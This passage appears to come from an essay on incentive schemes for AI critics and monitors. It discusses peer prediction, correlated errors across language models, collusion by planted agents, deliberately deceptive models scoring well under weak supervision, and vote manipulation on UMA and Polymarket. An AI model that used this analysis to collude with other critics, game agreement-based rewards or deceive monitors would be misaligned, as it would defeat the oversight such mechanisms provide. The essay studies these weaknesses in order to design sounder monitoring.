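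These payments depend on the system knowing the base rate of bad posts. If 2% of posts are bad and the system assumes 1%, a member who rejects everything earns about one token per post. Also, the author of a rejected post owes nearly 900 tokens in total and may prefer to come back under a new name.

The operator chooses the highest acceptable chance of missing a violation and makes the committee large enough to stay within it. Here, ten members would let through about 1.5 bad posts in 10,000 and reject about 16 good posts in 10,000, because a tie counts as a rejection. Starting with five members and adding five more only if fewer than four agree brings the average below 5.5 members, but lets through about six bad posts in 10,000. The total effort of monitoring a post also has to stay below the post's value to its author, which limits how small the error can get.

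The guarantee applies only if members monitor honestly. Accepting everything is also an equilibrium, in which the system detects nothing. Alechina and colleagues expect honest monitoring to prevail because most members of such a community want its standards upheld. AI critics may lack this preference unless they are trained to have it.

Random selection gives some protection against collusion. If ten of 500 volunteers collude, the chance that two or more of them land on a ten-member committee is below 1.5%. But an operator that created 100 of the 500 volunteers could get about 12% of a rival's acceptable posts rejected, and its agents would collect the rival's tokens each time.

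Violations that anyone can verify need a much simpler mechanism. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) handle them with one monitor per post, which receives 1/*b* tokens (100 in this example) for each violation it finds.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

Peer prediction treats agreement as evidence that both critics saw something real, but copies of one model also agree when they make the same mistake. If two copies of the weak critic always give the same report, each earns 0.110 points per action under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, nearly eight times what independent critics of the same quality earn.

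Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Better critics may therefore make less independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions.

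Those tests had known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to a judgment call, in which nine models from seven families decided how one sentence relates to another and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer. Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *φ*, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

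With *k* = 9 judges and a correlation of *φ* = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges would hardly help, because no panel with that correlation reaches 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

The Nottingham guarantee would not hold if the monitors made errors like these. Kohli's judges were individually wrong about a third of the time, much more often than the monitors in the example, so their figures can't be applied to it directly. But if ten monitors were copies that always made the same errors, the committee would miss 10% of bad posts instead of 0.015%.

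Choosing models from different companies does little to stop them from making the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. The rate of shared mistakes depends on how often each model errs as well as how much their errors overlap, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

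In the models' written answers, the average correlation was 0.25. If the weak critics' false alarms were that correlated, both would accuse about 14 of the same innocent actions a day instead of 2.5. Only 36% of their shared accusations would be right, compared with 77% if their errors were independent. They would earn 0.038 points per action instead of 0.014, and more than 60% of that would come from shared false alarms.

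Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without verdicts. They ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. A platform could ask its critics, in separate sessions, whether an action broke a rule and whether it complied. This check catches only contradictions, so critics that are consistently wrong in the same way pass it. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could show that at least 11% were.

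### Tests with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use several models as critics of another model's answers. For each pair of critics, they split the answers into two batches and count the four combinations of reports in each. A batch's score is

(both accuse × neither accuses) − (only A accuses × only B accuses)

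and the payment is the product of the two batches' scores. If one critic never accuses, both parts of the formula are zero, so it earns nothing. The paper proves that honest reporting is each critic's best strategy under certain assumptions, and reports accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods.

The critics came from different base models, which is sensible because this formula gives copies an even larger reward. Two copies never disagree, so the formula subtracts nothing. In the running example, each batch's score would be 7.7 times that of an independent pair, and multiplying the two scores would make the payment about 59 times as large.

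Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to full written answers. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after reading a second participant's answer. The more the second answer improves the estimate, the higher it scores. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on what the participants write, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

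The method is vulnerable when deception is common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers scored higher than honest models once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceivers. Average scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the two were negatively correlated (−0.56). This is discouraging for accusations that depend on judgment, which probably resemble the humanities more than mathematics.

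### Votes by token holders

Some blockchain services already settle disputes by agreement among jurors or voters. Kleros, an arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, and jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit to those who voted with it. UMA settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 according to the traders' site NexusFi. The outcome stands unless somebody objects within two hours. If people challenge the result twice, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and they too do better financially by voting with the majority.

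Paying voters simply for agreeing with each other gives each one a reason to predict the result, and someone with enough tokens can decide it. On Polymarket, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal resolved to "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder cast a substantial number of votes to keep that outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations.

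Many voters also have money on the outcomes. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May bitcoin sale* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that in most disputed markets more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes were too small to change the results. Polymarket said only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year.

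The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) covers a dispute over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. In June, 98.6% of the voting power supported "no", and traders protested. The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of who was right, because voters gain by joining whichever side they expect to win. UMA's system also has some central controls, including adjustable bonds, approved lists of proposers and limits on who can settle a question, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*.

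### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working system in which AI accusers depend on people's agreement. Contributors write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and volunteers rate the corrections. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large group with one point of view can't get a note published alone.

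X opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025. They have to earn the ability to propose notes, and Tech Edition (2025) reports that they can lose it if users don't find their notes helpful. Their stake is therefore access, but it is hard to judge how much losing it would matter because X has not published the enrollment criteria, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. A developer guide from X says every request must currently use a test mode that hides notes from the public, but AI accounts evidently do publish notes, so the guide may be out of date.

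Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, among notes with a final rating | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |

These are good results, but they imply that about four in five AI notes never got a final rating and only about two in 100 were rejected, so a careless writer would be slow to lose its access. The 88.8% also leaves out notes that the system held back because their support came from one political side. Raters complained most often that AI notes were unnecessary, which is a kind of false alarm.

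People do the rating here, so AI writers that share a mistake can't reward each other for it. A platform could get the same protection by adapting the random audits described earlier. It would compare each AI critic with a person on 2% of actions, without telling the critic which ones. The person's opinion doesn't have to be a final verdict, and an error that only the models share would no longer be rewarded. On the example platform, the sample would contain a violation only about once every five days, so a critic's pay for a month would depend heavily on about six actions.
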